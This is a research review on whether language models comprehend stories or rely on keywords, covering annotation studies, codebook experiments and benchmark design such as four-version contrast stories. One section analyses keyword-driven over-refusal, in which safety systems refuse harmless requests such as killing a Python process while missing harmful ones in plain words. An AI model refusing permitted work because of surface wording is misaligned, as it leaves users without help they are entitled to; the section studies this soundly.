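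The two human annotators also agreed least on initiating events and attempts, so part of the difficulty lies in the categories or the stories. Excluding the small model raises the mean to 0.567 for initiating events and 0.497 for attempts. On initiating events, R1 agreed with the annotators as well as they agreed with each other.

R1's lowest score was for place, where the instructions list obvious phrases such as "in a park" and "near a tree". A keyword matcher should have done well there, so at least one of R1's weaknesses doesn't fit the keyword account.

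### The keyword trap

Zhao and colleagues argue that models fell into a "keyword trap" when marking initiating events, citing one child's story as an example. In the seventh sentence, the child nearby is carrying a bunch of sausages. Qwen3 and the small model marked this as the dog noticing the sausages, although the sentence doesn't mention the dog. In the eleventh, the dog pesters the boy because it wants to eat the sausages. Both human annotators marked only a goal, while R1, V3 and Qwen3 marked a goal and an initiating event. The researchers attribute the first error to the word "sausages" and the second to "dog" and "sausages" together.

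The eleventh sentence is weak evidence for this. The instructions count a dog being "keen on the sausages" as an initiating event, and a dog that pesters someone for sausages must have noticed them and is clearly keen on them. The models may have followed the instructions more literally than the people did, or made a reasonable inference.

The seventh sentence is better evidence, because Qwen3 and the small model made the error despite an example in the instructions. In that example, a child arrives "holding sausages and a balloon", and the sample answer doesn't count the line as an initiating event.

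Even so, the word "sausages" may not have caused it. The instructions summarise the whole plot, including the moment when the dog notices the sausages. A model that expected every episode to have an initiating event might have looked for the sentence that came closest to one. It would then have been using its knowledge of story structure to fill a gap, rather than ignoring that structure. The instructions also call the sample phrases "keywords" and accept partial matches, which could encourage keyword matching even in a model that could do better.

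The errors on attempts are similarly ambiguous. When a child said that the boy "wanted to reach for the balloon", Qwen3 marked an attempt as well as a goal. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the verb "reach", and the instructions do say that wanting is not yet attempting. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation for V3, which marked both an attempt and an outcome when the boy "reached the balloon". But V3's attempt label is consistent with the instructions, which say that speakers express attempts with verbs for ongoing or completed actions.

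In other examples, the models went beyond the listed words. When one young adult said that the dog "set its eyes on that bag of roast chicken", all four models marked the initiating event, even though the sentence does not mention sausages. Three of them also added a second label. When another speaker said that the dog smelled the sausages, the three larger models accepted smelling in place of seeing, while the small model instead marked the boy getting his balloon back.

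The models agreed least with people on young adults' stories, with a mean κ of 0.588, compared with 0.729 for children's. The researchers think adults' more varied vocabulary and habit of packing several elements into one sentence confused the models. That would fit with the models relying on familiar phrasing, but the young-adult sample was only six stories by three people. R1 did best on older adults' stories, with a κ of 0.846.

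For practical work, the errors may matter less than the time saved. R1 labelled the full collection of 414 stories in about three hours, and people then spent about 21 hours checking its labels. Zhao and colleagues estimate that labelling everything by hand would have taken 69 hours. They don't report whether people who started from R1's labels reached the same answers as people who labelled the stories from scratch.

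### Point of view in two literary works

Narrative point of view also has an obvious side, who tells each event, and a subtler one, whose mind the reader can enter. In *FocalLens*, Alam, Rahman and Hoque (2026) had models label both for a visualisation tool. The second concerns focalization, a term from the narrative theorist Gérard Genette. They call focalization internal when the text gives a character's thoughts or feelings directly, and external when a reader can only infer them. "She felt a sudden wave of guilt" is internal, even though a third-person narrator reports it.

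The researchers tested GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Charlotte Perkins Gilman's short story *The Yellow Wallpaper* and Jane Austen's novel *Persuasion*. Two of the researchers worked together to produce the correct labels.

| Label and work | GPT-5.3, F1 | GPT-5.4, F1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of view, *The Yellow Wallpaper* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point of view, *Persuasion* | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
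| Internal focalization, *The Yellow Wallpaper* | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Internal focalization, *Persuasion* | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| External focalization, *The Yellow Wallpaper* | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| External focalization, *Persuasion* | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Alam and colleagues suggest that pronouns and similar cues made point of view easier to identify. In *The Yellow Wallpaper*, one woman tells the whole story as "I", so a rule that always picks the narrator would also score 1.00. *Persuasion* has a third-person narrator, and all three models did worse on it, but it is also much longer and has more characters.

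The models had almost no ability to distinguish cases of external focalization in *Persuasion* from other cases. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that the label applied in about 21% or 22% of cases, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 0.35. The models scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and their precision, 23% or 24%, was hardly above the base rate.

This might be a failure to understand the novel, or the definition could be the problem. In *The Yellow Wallpaper*, the narrator reports that her husband John thought some company might do her good. The researchers label John as externally focalized because the reader knows his thought only through her. A careful reader could object that the sentence states what he thought. The two researchers agreed on the labels through discussion, so there is no figure for how often independent readers would have chosen the same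 labels.

### Deaths in fan fiction

Identifying a death seems much easier than identifying whose mind a passage enters. In *Llamas Don't Understand Fiction*, Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues (2025) asked two models to list every death in 59 fan-fiction stories based on Greek myth and give the victim, killer and manner of death. The stories contain 246 deaths. The models were Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Both are well behind current systems.

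When given the full story, the models got every part right for 20% and 22% of the deaths they were scored on. The best result was 25%, when Llama 3.1 first wrote a summary focused on deaths and then extracted the deaths from that summary.

Most of the errors were omissions. When Llama 3.1 named a victim from a full story, it was right 77% of the time, but it found only 35% of the victims. A model that reported a death whenever a violent word appeared would probably produce many more false alarms. Keyword reliance could still explain some omissions, because authors often imply a death, as in "I saw her floating body".

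But Graciotti and colleagues also describe cases where a character clearly says that someone has died and both models leave the death out. Missing keywords can't explain these omissions. Given the full stories, Llama 3.1 got none of the 38 deaths in direct speech completely right, compared with 27% of those the narrator reported. Story length probably contributed, since errors increased with it.

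One false alarm came from the model's knowledge of mythology. Llama's summary of a story featuring Agamemnon, Cassandra and Clytemnestra added that Clytemnestra wanted revenge for the death of her daughter Iphigenia, which the story never mentions. The model then listed Agamemnon as having stabbed Iphigenia. Someone who saw only the final list might think the model had misread a violent passage.

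### Codebooks and everyday meanings

Social scientists write codebooks, documents that define each category and set rules for difficult cases. These definitions often differ from the everyday meanings of the labels. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". One research project counts rallies in support of a person as protests, while another excludes them. A model that uses its general idea of a protest may agree with most of the labels in either project without applying either definition.

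Some codebook distinctions closely resemble those between a goal, an attempt and an outcome. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for coding political events in which a man who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is making a threat. If he carries it out, he is protesting, and if he ends it after negotiations, he is yielding. The three reports have different labels even though they all contain "hunger strike".

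Adding definitions, examples and rules to the label names raised the average F1 of four small open models from 0.457 to 0.633. However, listing the same categories in reverse order changed 21.2% of the answers, although overall accuracy stayed nearly the same.

He and colleagues also replaced the names with labels such as LABEL_1, so that a model had to consult the definitions for each label's meaning. The models still reached an F1 of 0.519 with the full codebook, compared with 0.152 with only a few solved examples and no definitions. The models could therefore use definitions when the names were uninformative.

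### Definitions that contradict the labels

In a harder test, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made names and definitions conflict by moving every definition to a different label (*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*). For example, if the definition of a riot appeared under "assassination", a model that followed the codebook would label a riot "assassination". The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged over ten rearrangements.

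| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

The protest codebook has eight labels, so picking one at random would match the moved definition about as often as Mistral did. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was tested on a smaller scale with one rearrangement. It followed the moved definition in 24.5% of cases on each of the first two datasets and never on the third.

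Training on human-labelled examples made two small models more accurate with the original codebook, but it mainly made them keep more closely to the original labels. Relabelled examples in the prompt could counter this. Mistral's F1 under the moved definitions was about 0.02 when Mishra and colleagues showed it similar texts with the old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when they relabelled those texts to match the moved definitions. Mistral learned the new scheme more readily from examples than from definitions.

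It is less clear what such a test reveals about ordinary annotation. Someone who found the definition of a riot under "assassination" might reasonably assume the codebook had a misprint. Neither study gave people the same contradictory codebook. In the version that He and colleagues used, the prompt also kept some original label names elsewhere, so the models received conflicting instructions.

### Definitions that researchers really use

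A fairer test replaces one serious definition with another. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani et al., 2026) used competing definitions of six concepts from published datasets and studies. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B labelled the same texts under each definition. As a control, the researchers reworded some definitions without changing their requirements. If the models ignored definitions, replacing one with another should change no more labels than rewording it.

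| Concept | Labels changed by a different definition, Claude Sonnet 5 | Labels changed by rewording, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Assassination | 48.6% | 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 21.0% | 11.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Fake news | 61.0% | 22.2% |

For every concept and every model, using a different definition changed more labels than rewording did. The fake-news figures are unreliable because Sonnet tended to give every claim in a batch the same label. The small effect for hate speech is not very surprising, since the models found hate speech in at most 3.3% of those texts under any definition.

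The changes also went in the right direction. When a protest project tightened its definition, Sonnet moved 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 14 the other way. In one case, dozens of nurses picketed a hospital. All three models counted this as a protest under the 2021 rules but rejected it under the 2024 rules, each citing the new exclusion of pickets by striking workers.

These models therefore didn't simply apply the everyday sense of each label. But following a definition doesn't always require understanding how the parts of an event connect. Three of the four examples that Mamaev and colleagues describe depend on a single fact: whether 50 people took part, whether the victim died, or whether he was a soldier. A model could look for a different fact under each definition and still fail on a trope that depends on why someone acted. The researchers measured only how the labels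 changed, not whether they were correct.

Older models seem to have been harder to redirect. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether nine models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, could identify toxic online messages. Definitions, examples and other changes to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the answers that the models got wrong when given just the task's name, and 20.8% of those in which a model had expressed more than 90% confidence. The study used different texts and a different measure, so the contrast with Sonnet 5 doesn't establish that newer models follow definitions better.

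### When people disagree too

Comparisons with human labels usually count every disagreement as the model's mistake. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) challenge this practice in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labelled them independently, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, used the same codebooks.

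All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that the people also disagreed on. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among people and between people and models. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules. The low agreement between annotators in SemEval-2026 Task 4, the competition on story similarity, supports this conclusion.

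This makes a model's error weaker evidence that it relies on keywords. If careful people disagree about a text, a model that disagrees with one of them may have reached another reasonable reading. But equal agreement doesn't show that models and people use the same method. Both might rely on the same surface cue in easy texts and become uncertain in texts without one. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to apply.

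*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that high agreement among human annotators doesn't establish that the codebook supports each label. Annotators can share an unwritten convention, and a model can learn it from earlier labels. In the social-media trope dataset, for instance, a model that treated "children" as a sign of Defend the Weak could match human labels on most vaccine tweets.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

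Keyword reliance directly affects users when a safety system refuses a harmless request because of its wording. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, not hurt anyone, but the word "kill" is associated with violence. Keyword matching can also miss a dangerous request. Someone who asks which pills a grandmother wouldn't notice in her tea may be planning serious harm, although every word is ordinary.

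Deciding whether to refuse a request is therefore interpretive classification. The system has to work out who would do what to whom, and why, much as a reader does with the man who steps in front of a lorry. It often has less information than that reader, because a request may be a single sentence from a stranger.

A test of this behaviour needs at least three kinds of request: harmless ones with alarming words, harmful ones with the same words, and harmful ones in ordinary language. A system that relies on keywords will refuse the first two and answer the third. Harmless requests alone would make a poor test, because a system that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

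A system that refuses less often usually misses more harmful requests, unless it also gets better at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a system refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It misses 5 harmful requests and refuses 495 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its refusals are mistakes. If its developer raises the threshold for refusal until the system refuses only 1% of harmless requests, signal detection theory predicts that it will refuse about 83% of the harmful ones. It would then refuse 99 harmless requests but miss about 17 harmful ones.

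The toxicity experiments show how strongly a written policy can move such a threshold. Casanova and colleagues gave the models definitions from other datasets. The models labelled too few messages as toxic under narrow definitions of hate speech, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and too many under broad definitions, by 9 to 13 points. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it could not be used to detect that a definition was wrong for the task. The researchers measured labels rather than refusals, and a chatbot may answer a question about a message that it labels toxic.

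A refusal that looks like keyword matching may instead occur because the developer told the model to avoid a whole subject, or because a separate filter blocked the request before the model read it. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether the request is harmful can help distinguish these cases. If it correctly explains that the programmer only wants to stop a program, it can understand the request, and the refusal more likely comes from a cautious policy, a filter or a low threshold for refusing.

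## Designing tests that separate comprehension from pattern matching

A fair test of refusals includes harmless requests that use alarming words and harmful requests that do not. Similarly, a fair test of trope recognition needs stories that contain the trope's usual keywords but not its defining relation, and stories that contain the relation but not the keywords. The simplest way to get them is to write four versions of a story, one with both the keywords and the relation, one with only the keywords, one with only the relation, and one with neither.

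### Four versions of Kick the Dog

Kick the Dog requires an evil act that brings the character no apparent gain. Its most obvious keywords are "kicked" and "dog". Voss is cruel in all of these examples, and only the keywords and the gain vary.

| | He gains nothing, so the trope applies | He gains something, so it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords present | Voss came out of the bank and saw a dog asleep on the steps. He kicked it down them and walked on to his car. | Voss broke into the bank and found a dog asleep against the vault door. He kicked it out of the way and took the gold. |
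| Keywords absent | An old woman asked Voss which bus went to the hospital where her husband was dying. He knew, but he pointed her to a different one and strolled home. | An old woman asked Voss which bus went to the hospital where her husband was dying. He wanted the last seat on it, so he pointed her to a different one. |

Someone who goes by keywords will say "yes" to both stories in the top row and "no" to both in the bottom row, while someone who checks the relation will say "yes" to both stories in the left column. The 2024 experiment that inserted half a trope into a synopsis used only the top right combination.

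A real test would need longer stories. Here the gain is right next to the act, but in a 40-sentence synopsis the gold might turn up ten scenes after the kick, and a reader would have to connect the two.

### What two readers would score

Suppose a hypothetical reader, K, says "yes" to 90% of stories with the keywords and 10% of stories without them. Reader R does the same for the relation. If the keywords match the true label in 85% of ordinary texts, K is right 78% of the time (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10) and R is right 90% of the time. If the keywords matched the label 95% of the time, K would score 86%, and a researcher might well conclude that K was also responding to the relation, with slightly more errors than R.

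With equal numbers of the four versions, the keywords match the label only half the time. K's score falls to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 50%, while R's stays at 90%.

The share of "yes" answers in each cell is more informative than the total score. Let *Y* be that share, with a first subscript of 1 if the keywords are present and a second subscript of 1 if the relation is. Then

keyword effect = ½[(*Y*₁₁ + *Y*₁₀) − (*Y*₀₁ + *Y*₀₀)]

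relation effect = ½[(*Y*₁₁ + *Y*₀₁) − (*Y*₁₀ + *Y*₀₀)]

The table adds two readers who use both kinds of information. The first four columns of figures are "yes" rates, and the effects are in percentage points.

| Reader | Both present | Keywords only | Relation only | Neither | Keyword effect | Relation effect | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 80 | 0 | 50% |
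| R | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0 | 80 | 90% |
| Requires both | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40 | 40 | 70% |
| Accepts either | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 40 | 40 | 70% |

The last two readers have the same effects and the same score but make opposite mistakes. The reader who requires both misses the cruelty at the bus stop because nobody kicks anything, while the reader who accepts either wrongly says "yes" to the burglary. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates. The rates also show when a reader says "yes" to nearly everything, which brings both effects close to zero.

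Small samples would make these differences hard to detect. With 30 stories in each cell, either effect could easily be off by 10 points by chance, and occasionally by 18. With 400 in each cell, the occasional 18-point error would shrink to about 5.

### Controls for other explanations

A keyword effect can still have causes other than keyword reliance, and a relation effect can have causes other than comprehension. Each of these controls addresses one of those other causes.

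| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral insertion | Add an irrelevant passage of the same length | Any interruption changes the answer |
| Paraphrase | Reword the story and keep its meaning | The answer depends on one particular phrasing |
| New stories | Use unpublished stories | The model remembers the plot or its label |
| Partial text | Show only the answer options, or one sentence | The answer is obvious without the plot |
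| "None" option | Allow the model to reject every answer | The model had to pick something |
| Several annotators | Have people judge each item separately | The official label is wrong or debatable |
| Cited evidence | Ask for the deciding sentences, change them and ask again | The model made up its reasons afterwards |

Paraphrases matter because models change their answers even when the meaning stays the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) measured this in 23 models. On SQuAD, replacing words with equivalents lowered the average F1 by 3.38 points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 2.72. The changes also altered how the models ranked. On a test of general knowledge, larger models tended to lose more accuracy than smaller ones.

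Stronger models have the same weakness in logic problems. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of the original problems but was consistent across all the rewordings of a problem only 86.6% of the time. OpenAI's older o4-mini reached 96.9%. The consistency score is strict because a single error fails the whole set. A model that got each of five versions right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 86% of the time. Still, a keyword effect of a few points is hard to interpret until researchers know how much harmless rewording changes the same model's answers.

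Baselines that give a model only part of the text also need careful interpretation. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model given only the options might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three don't degrade, and reach the same answer by sensible reasoning. The toolkit therefore has models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags an item as flawed only if the answer is correct and the guessed question is wrong.

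*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both kinds of success among 12 reasoning models. On one item, a model answered correctly without seeing the question by picking the only option that wasn't a kitchen object. When the researchers changed the correct answer to a kitchen object, the model could no longer do this. For Kick the Dog, a useful baseline would be a model that sees each story's words in alphabetical order. If it could still label the stories correctly, their vocabulary would be enough to determine the labels.

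A "none" option can expose misreading, but it can also give a model credit for misreading. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that in about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty multiple-choice responses, the model reasoned wrongly but correctly chose "Something else". This probably happens because a wrong calculation produces a number that isn't among the options. Similarly, a model that misunderstood a fable might reject all four wrong morals because none of them fits its misreading. Models in the MORABLES fable test avoided "none", so the option can distort scores in either direction, and researchers should report results with and without it.

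### Labels and cited evidence

A test most clearly needs several annotators when its categories depend on literary judgement. In *LitVISTA*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people mark whether each event in a chapter advances the plot, elaborates on its current stage or suspends it. Agreement was only 0.49, compared with 0.76 when annotators marked which other event each one depends on.

The models' scores on those dependencies are hard to interpret as a measure of comprehension, because answer-format conventions can lower a score even when the labels are sound. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.73 and GPT-5 only 0.07, but GPT-5 with its thinking mode on reached 0.65. GPT-5's low score probably came from trouble with the numbering scheme that the answers had to follow, since thinking mode is unlikely to have improved its understanding of the chapters that much.

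The control for cited evidence changes the detail that a model says decided its answer. If the model's explanation is right, the answer should change too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this test to ordinary requests. When someone asked Gemma, a Google model, for a script about a tabloid headline that a *Gilligan's Island* star "Gave The Crew More Than Expected", it made up a story about secret donations to charity. When the researchers replaced "Crew" with "Fans", the story no longer involved charity.

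Another system also predicted whether the swap would matter. It put the chance at 0.34 from the transcript alone and at 0.20 after also seeing a written description of Gemma's internal state, which mentioned charity but didn't connect it with "Crew". The study presents this as a case where the description made the prediction worse, so it isn't typical, but it shows why researchers have to make the swap instead of judging how plausible an explanation sounds.

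For this control, the researcher should keep the kick in the first Voss story and add a gain, for instance by having Voss take a key from under the sleeping dog. A model that said "yes" because the kick gained him nothing should then say "no". Deleting the cited sentence about the kick would work less well because it removes both the story's keywords and its cruelty, so a changed answer wouldn't show which one the model had relied on. The researcher should also change a sentence that the model didn't cite, to check that the answer stays the same.

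### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Researchers have used parts of this design for years. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses accidental patterns in datasets. For example, in one collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when one sentence follows from the other, so a model can learn to treat "cat" as a sign that it doesn't follow.

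One remedy is to have experts make small edits to a test item that change its correct answer. In one item, a woman meets a former lover, "now a dissolute alcoholic", and the question is whether he is likely to drink every other night. In the edited version he keeps very healthy habits, so the correct answer changes. Such edits produce a contrast set *C*(*x*), a sample of inputs *x*′ within some small distance of the original *x*, most of which have a different correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly.

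A contrast pair is one row of the table of Voss stories, in which the two stories have the same keywords but different relations. If readers K and R make independent errors, K gets both stories in a pair right 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and R gets both right 81% of the time. Flipping a coin would get both right 25% of the time. Scoring by pairs therefore penalises a keyword matcher more heavily than scoring single stories does.

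Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original items. They report that one person could produce about 1,000 edited items in a week for many of the datasets. They advise against using a model to choose the edits, because the test would reflect that model's weaknesses.

Having a model write the edits can also make the test too easy. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) found that models often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original items. The researchers suggest using models to find likely weaknesses and people to write the difficult cases.

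*CoRE* (2025) applies such edits to five-sentence stories, changing one condition so that a character's goal succeeds or fails. The plot-hole test by Ahuja and colleagues makes a larger edit. A model has to say whether the story contradicts itself and identify both a sentence that contains the error and one that it contradicts. It gets no credit for correctly detecting a flaw if it picks the wrong sentences. One comparison system looks at only two sentences at a time, which provides a partial-text baseline for contradictions that need no wider context.

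### Tests that require a whole book

A keyword matcher can work from a fragment of the story, so another approach is to ask questions that no fragment can answer. For the NoCha test, described in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had readers of 67 recent novels write pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. The project page gives a pair about *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out which portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she uses her skills to work it out. The "key" is really a cure for a poison, so there is no portal to find. Both claims mention the same people and things, and the false one is arguably more plausible to someone who hasn't read the book.

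GPT-4o labelled both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. If its errors on the two claims were independent, it labelled about 75% of single claims correctly. Models did much better when one sentence in the book was enough to decide whether a claim was true. Their explanations were often inaccurate even when the label was right.

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) report in *PRELUDE* that models have largely mastered the public part of NoCha, and warn that newer models inevitably become familiar with its books. Their own test avoids published claims by having models invent backstories for characters in 13 novels. People who knew the novels well then labelled each of the 795 backstories as consistent with the book or not. By the researchers' count, 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the story.

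The table shows results on 100 items. The excerpts were 40 passages that a search system chose from the novel.

| Reader | Right | Right for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| People who knew the book | 82% | 79% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch, searching the web | 63% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with excerpts | 66% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the book | 65% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without the book | 69% | 43% |

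Unlike the 2024 trope study, this one judged people's reasons as well as the models'. People gave sound reasons for nearly all their right answers, while Gemini did so for under two thirds. Gemini's scores are close to those of a model that reasoned soundly on 43% of the items and flipped a coin on the other 57%, which would be right 71.5% of the time.

Some of the labels are debatable. The annotators decided that Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, could not have studied an Indian medical text in Goa, partly because he never shows medical knowledge in the novel. But they accepted that he studied chemistry at Bologna at age 12, which the novel doesn't mention either. The annotators still had substantial agreement (κ = 0.78).

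Excerpts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 63%, but Yu and colleagues never gave the models a complete novel. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models complete novels, using 103 in English and Chinese. They began with 11,584 questions and kept 1,124. They discarded most of the others because at least one of four strong models had answered them correctly without the book, which shows that models can answer many questions about published fiction from memory. On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7% without the book.

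| Model | Three passages | Repeated searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

The larger models used more of the novel than a few matching passages. They may have combined evidence from the whole book, or they may have found a single passage that the search had missed. The search often missed passages that mattered. After repeated searches, at least one model answered 72.6% of the questions that no model could answer from three passages. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could compare models' scores on the whole book with their scores on only the passages that people had marked as necessary.

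Du and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the longest novels as on the shortest. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) gave seven leading models different tasks, which were to summarise a novel's plot, describe its story world and say how much time passes in it. None of the models stayed reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. The two results are compatible because a model can look up many facts in a long book without keeping track of how long the story lasts.

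### What narrative benchmarks leave out

Tests of this kind cover only a small part of what readers do with stories. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) compares 50 tasks from narrative theory with 78 existing benchmarks, only 39 of which had publicly available data. The researchers estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of the tasks. Nineteen benchmarks concern the content of the story, such as its characters and plot, five concern the order and pace in which it unfolds, and only two concern how the narrator tells it. The researchers found no ready-made benchmark for style or for events.

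The gap in tests of events matters for tropes because Hamilton and colleagues classify causality as part of events, and the survey lists tests of motivation but none of causality. Kick the Dog depends on both a character's motive and what an act brings about. A model could pass separate tests of motivation and causality and still not notice that the same act is both cruel and pointless. The researchers acknowledge that their framework treats such abilities as separable and underplays how they interact.

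All but two of the benchmarks also assume a single correct answer, although, according to the framework, readers can differ about motives, causes and morals. The four Voss stories have the same limitation, since they work only if the gain is clear. A fairer test for a story with two defensible readings would be to ask many people the same question and check whether a model's answers divide in similar proportions.

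The 27% figure is a rough guide. It weights all 50 tasks equally, though nobody has established that they matter equally. It also leaves out most of the work from 2026 and collections of labelled events that nobody has turned into a ready-to-run test.

### Whether behaviour can show comprehension

A model that passes the four-story test with every control in place may still have found a better shortcut. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, writing that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong somewhere, but a pass can't confirm that it is right everywhere, because no test can include every possible story.

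The sceptic's point applies even to the four Voss stories. A reader who said "no" whenever a story mentioned something worth having would label all four correctly without knowing what the kick was for, because only the stories in the right column mention gold or a wanted seat. Another story can test for this shortcut. Voss steals the gold, and on the way out, with nothing in his path, he crosses the hall to kick a sleeping dog. The right answer is "yes" because the kick gains him nothing, but a reader using the shortcut would say "no" because the story mentions gold.

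To classify that story correctly, a shortcut has to connect the gain with a particular act. Further stories can make the correct answer also depend on who performed the act, whether he expected the gain, and whether he or somebody else received it. Paraphrases prevent the shortcut from depending on particular words, and new stories prevent it from depending on memory. Each control rules out more possible shortcuts, and a rule that passed them all would have to track who did what, why, and with what result. A reader has to track the same things to apply the trope's definition, so calling the rule a shortcut would do little to distinguish it from comprehension.

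The sceptic can reasonably answer that such a rule might work only on stories like those in the test. A person who can follow Voss's motives can also follow a jealous aunt's in a different kind of story, but the study of Potemkin understanding gives researchers reason not to assume the same of a model. A test for models therefore needs more variety than one for people, including tropes and genres that the designers have not used before. The variety needed depends on the range of stories a user wants labelled.

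Failures are also less conclusive than Gardner and colleagues' phrase suggests. A model can fail because it interpreted the question differently than intended or couldn't follow the answer format. A failure is evidence against comprehension only once the controls have made those explanations unlikely.

Researchers could settle some of the questions that behavioural tests leave open by using the ablation method of Liu and colleagues on a model as it classifies the four stories. If switching off a component removed the model's relation effect but left its keyword effect intact, the model would be detecting relations and keywords separately, and its correct answers on the hard stories would depend on detecting relations. Researchers would still need behavioural tests, because they would have to vary the stories to find out what the component responded to.

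Part of the dispute is over what "comprehension" means. Some people mean reliably giving answers that depend on the right relations in the story. Others mean something more, such as a conscious grasp of the story, which no pattern of "yes" and "no" answers could establish. The narrower sense is enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model's labels.

### How people would do

No one appears to have published results from the complete design on tropes, for either models or people. People would probably not match reader R. Surface resemblance affects which stories they remember, and in the ARN story-matching test it seemed to lower their accuracy slightly even when they could see both candidates. Suppose people said "yes" to 95% of the stories with both features, 20% of those with keywords only, 80% of those with the relation only, and 5% of those with neither. Their keyword effect would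 be 15 points and their relation effect 75. A model with the same rates would be doing about as well as people, so requiring a model to show no keyword effect at all would be too strict a pass mark.

A model can also reasonably use a cue when a synopsis doesn't mention whether Voss gained anything from the kick. The keyword effect indicates a fault only when the story makes the relation clear, so the annotators check that it does.

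People may also imagine events that a story doesn't contain. During trial annotation for PRELUDE, Yu and colleagues noticed that annotators who met a clear contradiction sometimes imagined an unseen event to explain it away. The researchers had to tell them to assume that nothing happened between the invented past and the start of the novel. Most disagreements among the three people who took the finished test came from overlooked information, which the researchers attributed to tiredness and imperfect memory.

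The human comparison therefore depends on how people take the test. Someone skimming a hundred synopses for a small fee might behave much more like K than someone reading ten with care. A fair comparison would use the same stories, the same definition of the trope and the same rule about filling gaps for people and models, and would report all four "yes" rates for both.
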